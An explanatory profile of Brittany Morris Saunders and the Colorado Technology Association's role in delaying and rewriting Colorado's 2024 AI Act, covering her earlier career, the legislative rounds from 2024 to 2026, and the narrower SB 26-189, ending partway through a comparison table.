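# Brittany Morris Saunders, president and CEO of the Colorado Technology Association: career and role in the state's AI law

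## What did Brittany Morris Saunders do before 2023, and what organization did she take over?

Brittany Morris Saunders is a Colorado economic development and public affairs executive. In December 2023, she became president and CEO of the Colorado Technology Association, the trade group for the state's technology companies. Five months later, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI, and she became one of the business leaders who pushed to delay and rewrite it.

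That law, the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), covered AI systems that companies and public bodies use in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The legislature replaced it in 2026 with narrower rules, SB 26-189. Before she worked on AI law, Morris Saunders worked in local government, consulting and corporate community relations. Much of that work involved attracting employers to a particular area and dealing with the officials who could help or hinder them.

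### Career before the association

Morris Saunders was senior vice president of CRL Associates, a Denver public affairs firm. She then became economic development director of Commerce City, a city of about 42,000 people northeast of Denver, where she worked under the name Brittany Morris. A city's economic development director tries to attract and keep employers, mostly by marketing land, speeding up permits and offering rebates on taxes and fees.

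The best-known project from those years is Commerce City's first economic development strategic plan, which the city council adopted unanimously on April 5, 2010. The plan laid out five to ten years of business recruitment in five target industries: firms that depend on Denver International Airport, advanced manufacturing, logistics, business services, and retail and leisure.

Accounts of her part in the plan differ a little. *Colorado Technology Association appoints new CEO* (BizWest, 2023) says she "developed" it, while *Morris Elected Chair of Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation's Professionals Group* (2011) says she "led the process to develop" it. According to the city's announcement, *Council adopts economic development plan, sets stage for future growth* (2010), Commerce City hired Angelou Economics, an Austin consulting firm, in June 2009 to lead the work alongside city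 staff and two advisory groups of residents, landowners and business people. The 2011 description is probably fairer, since the consultants did the competitive analysis and chose the target industries.

She described the rest of the job in an interview that the city conducted and published, *"We need to be sure that we are not left behind..."* (2010). In March 2010, while the recession was still hurting businesses, the city brought together local companies and companies thinking of moving there, and asked them what would help. They recommended simpler procedures and temporary incentives. The council approved their recommendations unanimously, and in May it adopted an incentive program. Homebuilders got $1,500 back for each house they built in the eligible period, and homeowners who repaired roofs and siding after a spring hailstorm got back half of their permit fees. The council also approved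 five agreements worth more than $500,000 with businesses that planned to create more than 250 jobs, or very roughly $2,000 per planned job.

The city issued 211 building permits in the first nine months of 2010, up from 130 in all of 2009, but a comparison with one recession year can't show how much of the increase came from the program's rebates. Morris Saunders was confident that the rebates had made building more viable, but acknowledged that builders had other reasons too. She also pointed to Cummins Rocky Mountain, an engine company that had agreed to open a diesel remanufacturing plant with 70 jobs at first and more than 140 later.

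She had no success to report on the office's top priority, a grocery store for the northern part of the city. The city had offered Walmart a package of incentives, but Walmart had still not said whether or when it would build. "What incentives can't change is the economic realities that a business faces," she said. When asked where she had fallen short, she named communication with residents.

In Commerce City, she gathered companies, found out what they wanted from government, and took their requests to elected officials, much as a trade association does. But she also had to answer to residents, some of whom were still waiting for a grocery store, because she worked for the government.

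In March 2011, her counterparts in the region elected her to a one-year term as chair of the professionals group of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation, a partnership of 70 cities, counties and development organizations. The post involved running the group's regular meetings and representing it before the corporation's executive committee.

She moved to the Downtown Denver Partnership, a nonprofit that promotes business and development in the city center, apparently later that year. Zonebourse's *Brittany Morris Saunders*, a profile on a French financial data site, lists her as the Partnership's vice president of public affairs since 2011. In September 2015 *AlumLine*, a newsletter for graduates of Denver leadership programs, announced her promotion to senior vice president of economic development and public affairs. She was in the 2009 class of one of those programs, Leadership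 Denver.

At the Partnership she ran economic development, marketing and communications, and public policy for the city center. She was also on the team that created Denver Startup Week, an annual series of free events for startup founders and employees. Startup Week is the clearest link to the technology industry in her career before Amazon. She shares credit for it with the rest of the team, and the 2023 announcements of her hiring describe her role that way.

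While holding these jobs, she also sat on the Denver Planning Board, a panel of citizens the mayor appoints to advise the city on land use and zoning. She had earlier been vice-chair of the Denver Women's Commission. According to the Colorado Politics article *Insider Morris Saunders joins Capitol insider firm Sewald Hanfling*, Mayor Michael Hancock appointed her to the Planning Board in 2010. But Hancock took office in July 2011, and the 2011 notice of her election as chair shows she was on the board by that March, so an earlier mayor must have appointed her first.

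As a member of the Planning Board, she was a defendant in one lawsuit, *Whitelaw v. Denver City Council*. The seven plaintiffs sued the council, the board, and the board's members in their official capacity, which means the claims were against their offices rather than against them personally.

She left the board in February 2017, when she joined Sewald Hanfling, a Denver public affairs firm with close ties to the state's Democratic leaders. Its two principals were R.D. Sewald, who had worked for Denver mayors Wellington Webb and John Hickenlooper, and Hanfling, who had worked on Hickenlooper's campaigns and helped elect Hancock. Hickenlooper was governor when she joined. Colorado Politics called Sewald Hanfling a "Capitol insider firm" and remarked that Morris Saunders needed no business card at the Capitol. In a tribute the firm supplied, Hancock called her "one of the emerging political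 leaders of Denver."

The same report gives her title as "president of local affairs," while the 2023 announcements give it as just "president." She may have been promoted, or the announcements may have shortened her title.

Firms of this kind help clients win support from officials and the public. BizWest credits her with leading the firm's work on three matters:

- the redevelopment of the 16th Street Mall, the pedestrian and bus street that runs through downtown Denver;
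- Colorado's pursuit of a Winter Olympic Games, which stalled in December 2018 when the US Olympic Committee chose Salt Lake City as its candidate;
- the response to COVID-19, and the recovery from it, in Adams County, which includes Commerce City.

From there she went to Amazon as head of community affairs, a role that in most large companies covers relations with local governments, charities and residents where the company operates. The 2023 announcements do not give her territory or the date of the move, but she did pandemic work for Adams County before it, so she moved in 2020 at the earliest.

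The only source for her education is her Zonebourse profile, which lists an undergraduate and a graduate degree from the University of Colorado, without subjects or years. The profile still listed her in the Downtown Denver Partnership job that she left in 2017, so it needs confirmation from an official biography.

### The 2023 appointment

The vacancy arose in July 2023, when Frannie Matthews announced that she would step down at the end of the year after five years as president and CEO. She had previously spent 18 years at IBM, where she was senior executive for Denver, and more than two years on the association's board, according to BizWest's *Colorado tech group hires Matthews as CEO president* (2018). In 2016, the association had named Andrea Young, chief information and chief technology officer of a Boulder company, as CEO, according to BizWest's *Colorado Technology Association names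 Boulder exec CEO* (2016).

Both women had spent their careers inside technology companies. Morris Saunders had worked for one, Amazon, but in community relations, and her published record includes no job running a technology business or department. Her strengths were her knowledge of Colorado's governments and the people in them.

Explaining the choice, board chair Mark Fitzgerald said he expected her to make the association a stronger "catalyst for economic development" and to help the region gain skilled technology workers and new technology. Morris Saunders spoke of driving growth, fostering diversity and keeping Colorado at the forefront of technology. Hickenlooper, by then a US senator, also endorsed her, saying "we couldn't ask for a better leader," according to Dennis Huspeni's *Metro Moves* business column in the Denver Gazette. These remarks all come from the association's own news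 release, which several outlets reprinted in part, so they show what the association wanted to announce and are not independent judgments of her.

None of that coverage mentions AI or regulation. Nobody quoted in December 2023 seems to have expected one state law to take up so much of the new chief executive's time.

She started on December 11, 2023. Her first large task was to develop a four-year strategic plan with the staff, the board and the member companies, as The Business Times reported in *Colorado Tech Association names new executive*. The announcements did not describe the plan's contents.

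### The association and its members

A trade association is an organization that companies in one industry pay to do work that would be costly or awkward to do alone. Lobbying is the main example. A small software company cannot keep someone at the state Capitol to read every bill, and a large one may prefer that criticism of a popular bill come from a whole industry. A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that a favorable law helps even companies that paid nothing toward winning it. Associations therefore also sell things that companies get only by joining or attending, such as events, training and introductions to customers.

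The Colorado Technology Association's mission is to sustain a "high-growth technology ecosystem" in the state and to be "the voice and champion for technology companies of all sizes." When she was appointed, The Business Times reported that the association had more than 300 member companies and a wider network of 18,000 leaders.

The Colorado Technology Association's members include organizations outside the technology industry. Its *Member Directory* listed twelve members under the letter T in May 2026, including TikTok, the cybersecurity company Tanium, and Trimble, a maker of positioning technology in Westminster, Colorado. The twelve also include TriNet, which handles payroll and personnel matters for smaller businesses, along with staffing agencies, a law firm and a chapter of the public speaking club Toastmasters. TikTok, Tanium and TriNet give California addresses, so a company need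 not have its headquarters in Colorado to belong. One letter is a small sample, but it includes companies that make software and companies that mainly use it, and the Colorado AI Act would place duties on both.

The same mix appears on the board, which had 39 members on the Colorado Technology Association's *Board of Directors* page in May 2026. Oracle, Accenture, Comcast Business and Arrow Electronics had seats, as did a bank, a health care company and several law firms. Four members worked for public bodies:

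- David Edinger, chief information officer of the State of Colorado, in the Governor's Office of Information Technology;
- Suma Nallapati, chief information officer of the City and County of Denver;
- Al Gardner, head of Denver's Department of General Services;
- Michelle Bourgeois, chief technology officer of the St. Vrain Valley school district.

The list may be somewhat out of date, since elsewhere the association names a different chair for 2026. Public technology officials have an interest in the association because their offices buy what its members sell. Edinger's seat is the most striking of the four because he works for the governor, who signs or vetoes the bills on which the association lobbies. A board seat gives the association and the administration a standing point of contact, though it does not commit an official's office to the association's positions.

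The association describes its board as "collectively representing almost half of all tech employees in the state," but does not explain how it counted. The phrase can only refer to people who work for the organizations connected with the board. Those employees did not choose the association to speak for them, and their interests may differ from their employers', for instance on a law about automated hiring.

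The association raises money from members, sponsors, and other supporters it calls "investors" and "partners." It sells memberships in tiers, including one for academic, government and nonprofit bodies. Sponsors help pay for its events, the largest of which combines a conference, the Colorado Tech Summit, with an awards ceremony that the association has held since 2001. The 2026 event drew 573 registrations from 196 organizations, according to the Colorado Technology Association's *APEX Awards* page, and the next is on February 18, 2027. Neither that page nor the member directory lists dues or sponsorship amounts, so they do not show how much of the budget any single company provides.

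Apart from AI, the Colorado Technology Association's stated priorities are broad. Its *About* page has one line on policy, "We advocate for policies that support the technology industry," without mentioning a specific bill or issue. The page is more specific about economic development, where the association supports statewide projects and works with partners to increase the supply of skilled workers.

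As president and CEO, Morris Saunders chooses the winner of the association's annual Advocate of the Year award, which recognizes leadership on policies and ideas that help the state's technology industry. Her predecessors often gave it to politicians, including Hancock, US Senator Michael Bennet and several state legislators. Since she took over, it has gone to Eve Lieberman of the state's economic development office, the quantum technology consortium Elevate Quantum, and the leaders of Tech Talent Denver, a workforce group. Three awards are thin evidence, but they fit the emphasis on growth and hiring she brought to the job.

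The association lists Sewald Hanfling, the firm where Morris Saunders was president, as its government affairs consultant. Such consultants advise clients on dealing with legislators and officials, and usually lobby for them. The association therefore gets its advice on government from her former colleagues. It publishes this openly, and the arrangement is no sign of wrongdoing. The listing dates from August 2026 and does not show when the association first hired the firm, which could have been before she arrived.

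The consultant is probably important because the staff is small. The same page lists four employees, who handle operations and programming, corporate relations, membership sales and events, and none has a policy title. Lobbying would then fall mostly to the chief executive and the outside firm, which may partly explain why her name is on so much of what the association published about the AI law.

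### Whether she still holds the post

Morris Saunders was president and CEO at least until September 2025, the date of a copy of the Colorado Community College System's *Foundation Board of Directors* page that gives her title. She sits on the board of the foundation, which supports the state's community colleges. That same month, the association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the statewide business lobby, jointly defended the delay of the AI law in *From pause to possibility* (Colorado Politics, 2025). In March 2026, she and Loren Furman, the chamber's president, published a follow-up, *From pause to progress* (Morris Saunders and Furman, 2026). They describe the earlier article as something "we wrote," so she was very likely still speaking for the association.

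It is unclear whether Morris Saunders still led the association in August 2026. Its team page that month did not include her or list anyone else as president or CEO. The post may have been vacant, or the page may have covered only staff below the chief executive. The local business press covered the arrivals of Young, Matthews and Morris Saunders, so it would probably have covered her departure too, but no report of a departure or a successor has turned up.

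## How did AI regulation become a central issue of her tenure?

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024 and promised within a month to revise it. Because of that promise and because the act would not take effect until February 1, 2026, most of the act remained open to negotiation for well over a year. The association took part in every round.

### What the act required

Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored the bill to keep AI systems from discriminating against people in important decisions. Both chambers passed the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Most of its duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending and other financial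 services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the result. A company therefore could not avoid the law just by having a person make the final choice. Spreadsheets, calculators and spell-checkers fell outside the law unless their output was a substantial factor in a decision.

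Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The discrimination did not have to be intentional, because the act's definition covered unlawful effects as well as unlawful treatment. Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the act also listed specific duties. If a company carried them out, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

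Suppose a Denver delivery company with 200 employees buys software that scores job applicants, and its recruiters interview only the top scorers. The software maker is the developer and the delivery company the deployer. The developer would have had to tell the delivery company what kind of data it had trained the software on, how it had tested for bias, what risks remained and how to monitor the scores. It would also have had to publish a summary of its high-risk products and how it managed their risks. If it found that the scores had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

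The delivery company would have had the longer list:

- run a risk management program, with named procedures and staff for finding and reducing discrimination;
- complete an impact assessment of the software, and repeat it every year and after any substantial modification;
- tell applicants, before the decision, that the software would play a substantial part in it;
- give each rejected applicant the main reasons, the type and source of the data used, a chance to correct errors, and an appeal to a human where technically feasible;
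- publish a summary of the high-risk systems it used;
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

A company with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program, the assessment and the public summary if it met certain conditions, but it still had to give applicants the notices and the appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, though people kept their existing rights to sue for discrimination. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation and otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework.

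### The association's objections in 2024

The association wrote to Polis on May 16, the day before he signed the bill. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), the association called the lawmaking "rushed," objected that the definition of AI could describe all software, and warned that people could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse." The Sun attributed the letter to the association and did not quote Morris Saunders.

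The complaint about speed was fair, since the bill went through the legislature in under four weeks, according to AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a letter from 16 other organizations. Rodriguez had matched his bill to one in Connecticut, so Colorado companies often had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what would change in their own state. The Connecticut bill then failed under threat of a veto.

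The association was also right about appeals, since a rejected applicant could appeal without alleging discrimination. Its point about the act's very broad definition of AI is weaker, because the main duty that applied to every AI system was to tell consumers they were dealing with one, unless that was obvious.

Other groups went further. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill, and The Gazette reported that the Consumer Technology Association, a national group with the same initials as the Colorado association, did too. Some of the technology industry supported the law. Workday, which makes human resources software, congratulated Polis on it while agreeing that it had room for improvement.

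Polis signed the bill "with reservations" on May 17. On June 13 he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published an open letter (State of Colorado, 2024) that accepted much of the industry's case. They promised to narrow the definition of AI, to focus on developers instead of small companies that use purchased software, and to have the attorney general investigate after the fact instead of requiring disclosures in advance. They also said they were open to delay. After that, the association could ask the state to keep these promises.

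The formal venue was the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which another 2024 law required to recommend changes by February 1, 2025. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists 26 members, including Morris Saunders; Rodriguez, who was the chair; Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce; and several consumer and labor advocates.

On December 20, 2024, the association presented its proposals jointly with the Chamber and TechNet, a national technology lobby. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), their slide deck, opened with the June letter. The groups mainly asked for narrower definitions, an end to mandatory self-reporting, and a chance to fix violations before enforcement. They also wanted to replace the consumer's right to appeal with a right to report concerns to the attorney general, and to let the attorney general demand company records only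 with reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The slides listed a delay to 2027 near the end, under "Other Proposals."

The task force settled very little. Its members had split into industry and public-interest camps, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. The final report found "firm disagreement" over the duty of care, appeals, the chance to fix violations, the small-business exemption and trade secrets. It described agreement as more likely on how to define consequential decisions, and recommended further discussion.

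### The 2025 bill she opposed

Rodriguez introduced his revision, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. A Senate committee heard it on May 5. Morris Saunders, the first witness, "testified in opposition to the bill," according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). Three other witnesses for the association also opposed it.

The association took a harder line than most of its allies. TechNet and the state's bankers testified that day in favor of amending the bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) reproduces the lobbying register, which lists the Colorado Chamber, Google and Amazon as "Amending" and the association as "Opposing" from April 30. The register lists Sewald Hanfling among the association's lobbyists, so her former firm was working for it by then.

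Her reasons are less clear than her position because the official summary gives no arguments. McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025) reports that witnesses at the hearing thought the definition of a consequential decision was still too broad, the monitoring duties technically unworkable and the notices too intrusive. She probably shared at least some of those objections, which resemble the association's earlier ones.

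It is also uncertain which version she had in mind. Rodriguez opened the hearing by distributing amendment L.017, a "strike below" amendment, meaning one that replaces the whole text of a bill. The committee never voted on it. The formal text was still the introduced bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which met many of the association's December requests but not all of them:

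| December 2024 request | SB 25-318 as introduced |
|---|---|
| Narrow "algorithmic discrimination" | Yes: only violations of existing anti-discrimination laws |
| Clarify the duty of care | Went further and repealed the duty |
| End mandatory self-reporting | Yes |
| Delay to 2027 | Mostly: enforcement and most duties from January 1, 2027, but consumer notices from May 1, 2026 |
| Turn appeals into reports to the attorney general | Partly: appeals stayed, but only for decisions that relied on wrong data or unlawful information, and not where someone else had already won the only opening |
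| Restore a chance to fix violations | No: a company had to fix a violation within seven days, and show that it was not negligent and that fewer than 1,000 people were affected |
| Limit the attorney general's demands for records | No |

The bill would also have required impact assessments to cover accessibility, labor law, privacy and deceptive trade practices. Deployers would have had to tell each consumer the name of the software, who developed it and how it evaluated the consumer. A deployer that could not make accurate disclosures would have been barred from using the system. The bill would also have removed an exemption for some health care recommendations.

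Consumer advocates thought the industry had little to complain about. "Industry got nearly all of the changes it wanted," Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in MultiState's *Colorado Proposes Narrowing of Landmark AI Law* (2025), while public interest groups got "only a fraction." The text supports him on the scope of the law. Risk programs and impact assessments would have applied only where no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The imaginary delivery company would have been exempt from the deployer duties for its hiring software until spring 2030, provided it used the software as intended, kept it from learning from company data, and shared any suitable impact assessment the developer supplied.

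But Scherer overstated the case on enforcement, where the bill omitted two of the association's main requests and made the existing defense harder to use. A company worried mainly about penalties could reasonably have disliked the bill even if it meant less paperwork.

Attorney General Phil Weiser also found the bill inadequate. His written testimony that day, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), argued that developers should be responsible for impact assessments and that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. If legislators could not fix the bill in the two days left, he wanted a one-year delay. His testimony is better evidence for delay than anything the industry offered, because he would have had to enforce the law and had no compliance costs to avoid.

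Rodriguez himself moved to kill the bill, and the committee agreed, 5–2. Simon reports in *Colorado's AI Act* that a late attempt to pass a delay also failed that month when Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, filibustered it.

### The request for a delay to 2027

After the session, Morris Saunders's main public demand was to delay the law. She told Denver7 that the association was focused on moving the date "to at least 2027" to allow time to address its "serious concerns with the law." The station's report, *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado's AI law as Congress weighs ban* (Richard), described the industry's wider argument that companies could not comply with all the rules by February and that jobs were at risk.

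Saunders had just opposed SB 25-318, which would have delayed most of Colorado's AI law until 2027 but also settled its content. A delay alone would leave the content open for another session, in which the association might get better terms.

Titone saw a simpler motive. She told Denver7 that the sponsors had tried to work with the industry, but "they're more interested in trying to get the law to go away altogether." The association's written proposals don't support this. In them, it asked for amendments to the act, some of them substantial, that would have kept its basic structure. But Titone had some reason for suspicion, since the association had turned down a bill with large concessions and then asked for more time. A company could want a delay whether it hoped to improve the law or get rid of it, so the request doesn't show which the association wanted.

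Not every small technology company agreed with the association. Kelly Kinnebrew, a Boulder psychologist who had built an AI platform and testified against the 2024 act, told Denver7 that SB 25-318's exemptions for startups were "important improvements."

### The August 2025 special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21 to close a $783 million budget gap, and added the AI law to the agenda. More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver count that Simon cites. Legislators introduced four competing bills, which the Chamber described in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session* (2025):

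- SB25B-004, from Rodriguez, would have replaced the act's main provisions with disclosure rules for "algorithmic decision systems."
- SB25B-008 would have repealed the act's consumer protections and relied on existing anti-discrimination law.
- HB25B-1008, a bipartisan bill, would have applied existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws to AI, with a limited duty to tell people when they were dealing with it.
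- HB25B-1009 would have limited the act to decisions about employment and public safety, and delayed it to August 1, 2027.

The Chamber's technology group sought amendments to Rodriguez's bill and HB25B-1008 and monitored the other two bills. It did not endorse outright repeal, although a repeal bill was under consideration.

At the first hearing on SB25B-004, on August 21, Morris Saunders testified "to amend" the bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). This was a softer position than her opposition in May. Twenty-six witnesses supported the bill, most of them from consumer, disability, labor and civil liberties groups. Fourteen, including two state officials, wanted amendments, and three opposed it. The committee amended the bill and passed it 4–3.

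The hardest dispute was about who should pay when an AI system discriminates. Rodriguez wanted joint and several liability. Under this rule, if a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and found the delivery company 70% at fault and the software maker 30%, the applicant could collect the whole sum from either company. If the software maker paid it all, it could try to recover $70,000 from the delivery company, but it would bear that loss if the delivery company had gone bankrupt.

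The bill at first protected developers who had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse and could not have foreseen it. On August 24, Rodriguez proposed an amendment without those protections. A developer would share liability if the deployer used the system for its advertised purpose, used it in a way the developer could reasonably expect, or had not materially altered the system's output with its own data and judgment. A court would still divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, according to The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*.

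At the hearing, Rodriguez had asked Adams Price, chair of the association's board, whether a developer should be liable if a customer uses its AI unmodified and as intended, and it causes harm. Price replied that "someone should have liability," but not both companies. He argued that a developer has no relationship with the applicant and cannot see how the customer uses the system.

That argument works best when the customer has customized the software or fed it bad data. It is much weaker in the case Rodriguez described, where the product may be at fault and the customer may be unable to tell. Price was also answering "as a developer," while the association's members include many companies that only use AI and might have welcomed sharing the liability. Rachel Beck of the Chamber's foundation said developers and companies that use AI both wanted to answer only for what they controlled. The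 state's chief data officer, Amy Bhikha, warned that vendors' misuse of AI could leave the state with "substantial legal liability."

The association negotiated in a business coalition with the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. The Chamber's later *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* says that the Chamber and the association "worked in good faith" with Rodriguez, consumer groups and labor. None of these accounts describes what Morris Saunders herself proposed in the talks.

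By Sunday night, leading Democrats thought they had the framework of a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a proposed requirement that deployers list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced an adverse decision, and he had offered a delay of about three months. He also withdrew the liability amendment to keep the talks going, but the deal failed on Monday. Titone took her name off the bill that night.

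Both sides said the deal failed over liability, but each blamed the other. Rodriguez said business, consumer, labor and education groups had come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." The Chamber said the liability terms would have been unique to Colorado and would have raised legal risks for all businesses.

Rodriguez then cut his bill to a single change, moving the AI law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The sponsors of HB25B-1008 had already reduced their bill to a delay until October 2026. An early draft of Rodriguez's bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Measures Effective No Later Than June 30, 2026, to Increase Transparency* (2025), had the June 30 limit in its title, so the bill was never a promising way to delay the law until 2027.

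Morris Saunders welcomed the result as an "opportunity to work collaboratively on practical solutions." Simon, who is critical of the industry, considered it a failure because companies had won no exemptions, no narrower scope and no protection from liability. He was right about the law's content, which had not changed. But the association got a five-month delay, six months short of reaching 2027, and one more regular session in which to seek a rewrite.

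## What part did she play in replacing the law, and did the association get what it wanted?

Morris Saunders defended the 2025 delay in print, welcomed in March 2026 a framework for a new law, and testified for the resulting bill that May. SB 26-189 gave the association most of what it had requested in December 2024, and more than it had requested on some points. Her influence on that result is harder to measure, because a working group negotiated the framework in private.

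### The argument for a pause

In "From pause to possibility," a September 2025 opinion piece in Colorado Politics, the association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce argued that the delay was "not a setback" but a chance to get AI regulation right. They said good rules create opportunity and trust, while rushed ones discourage investment and leave "responsible employers exposed." They wanted legislators, businesses and consumer advocates to build on existing progress "rather than starting over," and did not ask the state to scrap the act.

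The follow-up, "From pause to progress," appeared in March 2026. In it, Morris Saunders and Furman wrote that they had asked state leaders to pause, bring in more voices and take the time to get the law right, and "that is exactly what happened."

The delay led to an agreement, which the 2024 task force and the special session had failed to produce. The extra time probably wasn't the only reason, since the task force had also had months to talk and the new group worked differently.

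### The working group

Polis convened the Colorado AI Policy Working Group by letter on October 13, 2025, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group* (2025). It had 19 voting members and two non-voting ones, though The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado's AI regulations* (2025) reported 18 members. Members came from AI developers, organizations that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups. The group had no lobbyists or lawmakers, unlike the larger 2024 task force, which included lobbyists and four lawmakers. A professional facilitator ran the new group's talks.

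Only five people from the task force returned, so the working group included new people. But it was smaller than the task force, and the public could not follow most of its discussions.

The group's design came more from the Chamber than from the association. The Chamber had proposed a similar group with a mediator in August, and Furman said she had suggested a facilitator a year earlier. Two other members carried proposals between the sides: Adam Burrows, co-founder of the venture capital firm Range Ventures, and Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project, an advocacy group. Burrows had testified against Rodriguez's bill in the special session. He said liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours, according to The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026).

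The association had a seat, but the news reports do not name the person who filled it. It may have been Morris Saunders, who had served on the 2024 task force and spoke for the association when the framework came out. The association could also have sent someone from its board or a member company.

### The March 2026 framework

Polis announced the framework on March 17, 2026 (Mayer Brown, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, 2026). It would replace most of the act's duties to prevent discrimination with duties to inform people. Developers would tell deployers how a system worked and where it should not be used. Deployers would tell people when they used such a system for a consequential decision, and would explain the system's role within 30 days if the decision went against the person.

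The framework dropped the joint and several liability that had helped defeat the special-session deal. Courts would instead divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each had done. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) adds that a developer would bear no fault if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or contracted for.

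In the earlier example of the rejected applicant who wins $100,000, each company would apparently owe only its share. If the delivery company went bankrupt, the software maker would still pay only $30,000, and the applicant would lose the other $70,000.

That was close to what Adams Price, the association's chair, had wanted in August 2025, when he argued against holding both the developer and its customer liable. But a developer could still owe damages if its product discriminated while a customer used it as intended. The framework also left contracts between developers and customers enforceable, so a developer with enough bargaining power could try to pass its costs to its customers. The association has members on both sides of such contracts.

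Polis called the agreement unanimous. *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, by Coltrain and Klamann, reported that every voting member backed it, but that nearly all voted for "targeted revisions," meaning they wanted amendments. The association was among those seeking changes, while Burrows was one of the few who accepted the agreement as written. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) quoted Titone as saying there were "many caveats to their 'yes' votes."

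The revisions the association wanted are unknown. Near the end, members were still arguing over whether to exempt hospitals and insurers, but nothing connects the association to that dispute. Its December 2024 proposals show its general interests, but they were 15 months old by then and concerned a different text. In her statement, Morris Saunders said only that she looked forward to "seeing this progress reflected in the forthcoming legislation" and to continuing the discussion.

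### From framework to law

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026, 12 days before the session ended. The bill was almost identical to the working group's draft, according to Woodruff (2026), in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. The one important change was that companies would have 60 days, rather than up to 90, to fix a violation before they faced penalties, and would lose this right in 2030. Rodriguez had compared the longer version to a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

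A Senate committee heard the bill on May 5, exactly a year after Morris Saunders testified against SB 25-318. This time she testified in support, as did Annette Quintana, the association's other witness, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The summary does not include her arguments. The simplest explanation is that the text was now much closer to what the association had requested.

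Some groups on the other side moved the opposite way. In August 2025, the Colorado General Assembly recorded support for Rodriguez's bill from Consumer Reports, the workers' rights group Towards Justice, the research institute Data & Society and a communications workers' union. In May 2026, all four asked for amendments.

The association was also friendlier to the bill than some of its allies were. The Colorado Chamber testified to amend it, although Furman thought it struck a reasonable balance, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a national trade group, had announced its objections the day before in *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026). In 2025, by contrast, the association had opposed a bill that the Chamber was willing to amend.

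The committee approved the bill 5–0. It passed the Senate 34–1 on May 7 and the House 57–6 on May 9, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, and Polis signed the bill two days later. The main requirements of the 2024 act never took effect.

### Other pressures on the legislature

The association was one of several forces behind the change. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act as unconstitutional, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The US Department of Justice also challenged the act, and Weiser agreed that month to suspend enforcement.

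The suit came three weeks after the framework, so it can't have influenced the framework's terms. But it may have helped the bill pass, because legislators who preferred the 2024 act could no longer count on that act being enforced from June.

President Trump had already issued an executive order in 2025 against what he called "excessive state regulation" of AI. Rodriguez described the narrower bill as partly a response to the administration's change of direction. He also blamed the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent to influence AI policy. In February 2026, the software company Palantir decided to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and some critics of the 2024 act blamed the act for the decision.

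Federal pressure continued after the new law. In July 2026, Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* reported that a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement suggested federal law might override even SB 26-189. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that much of the administration's criticism still concerned the act Colorado had just repealed.

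### How the new law compares with the association's requests

The requests below come from the association's December 2024 slides, unless the table gives another source. "Not stated" means the slides list no request on that point.

| Disputed point | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Association's documented request | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Narrower definitions of the main terms | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
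| Impact assessments | Required of deployers every year and after substantial changes | Not stated | Not required |
| Risk programs | Required of deployers | Count recognized risk frameworks as compliance | Not required |
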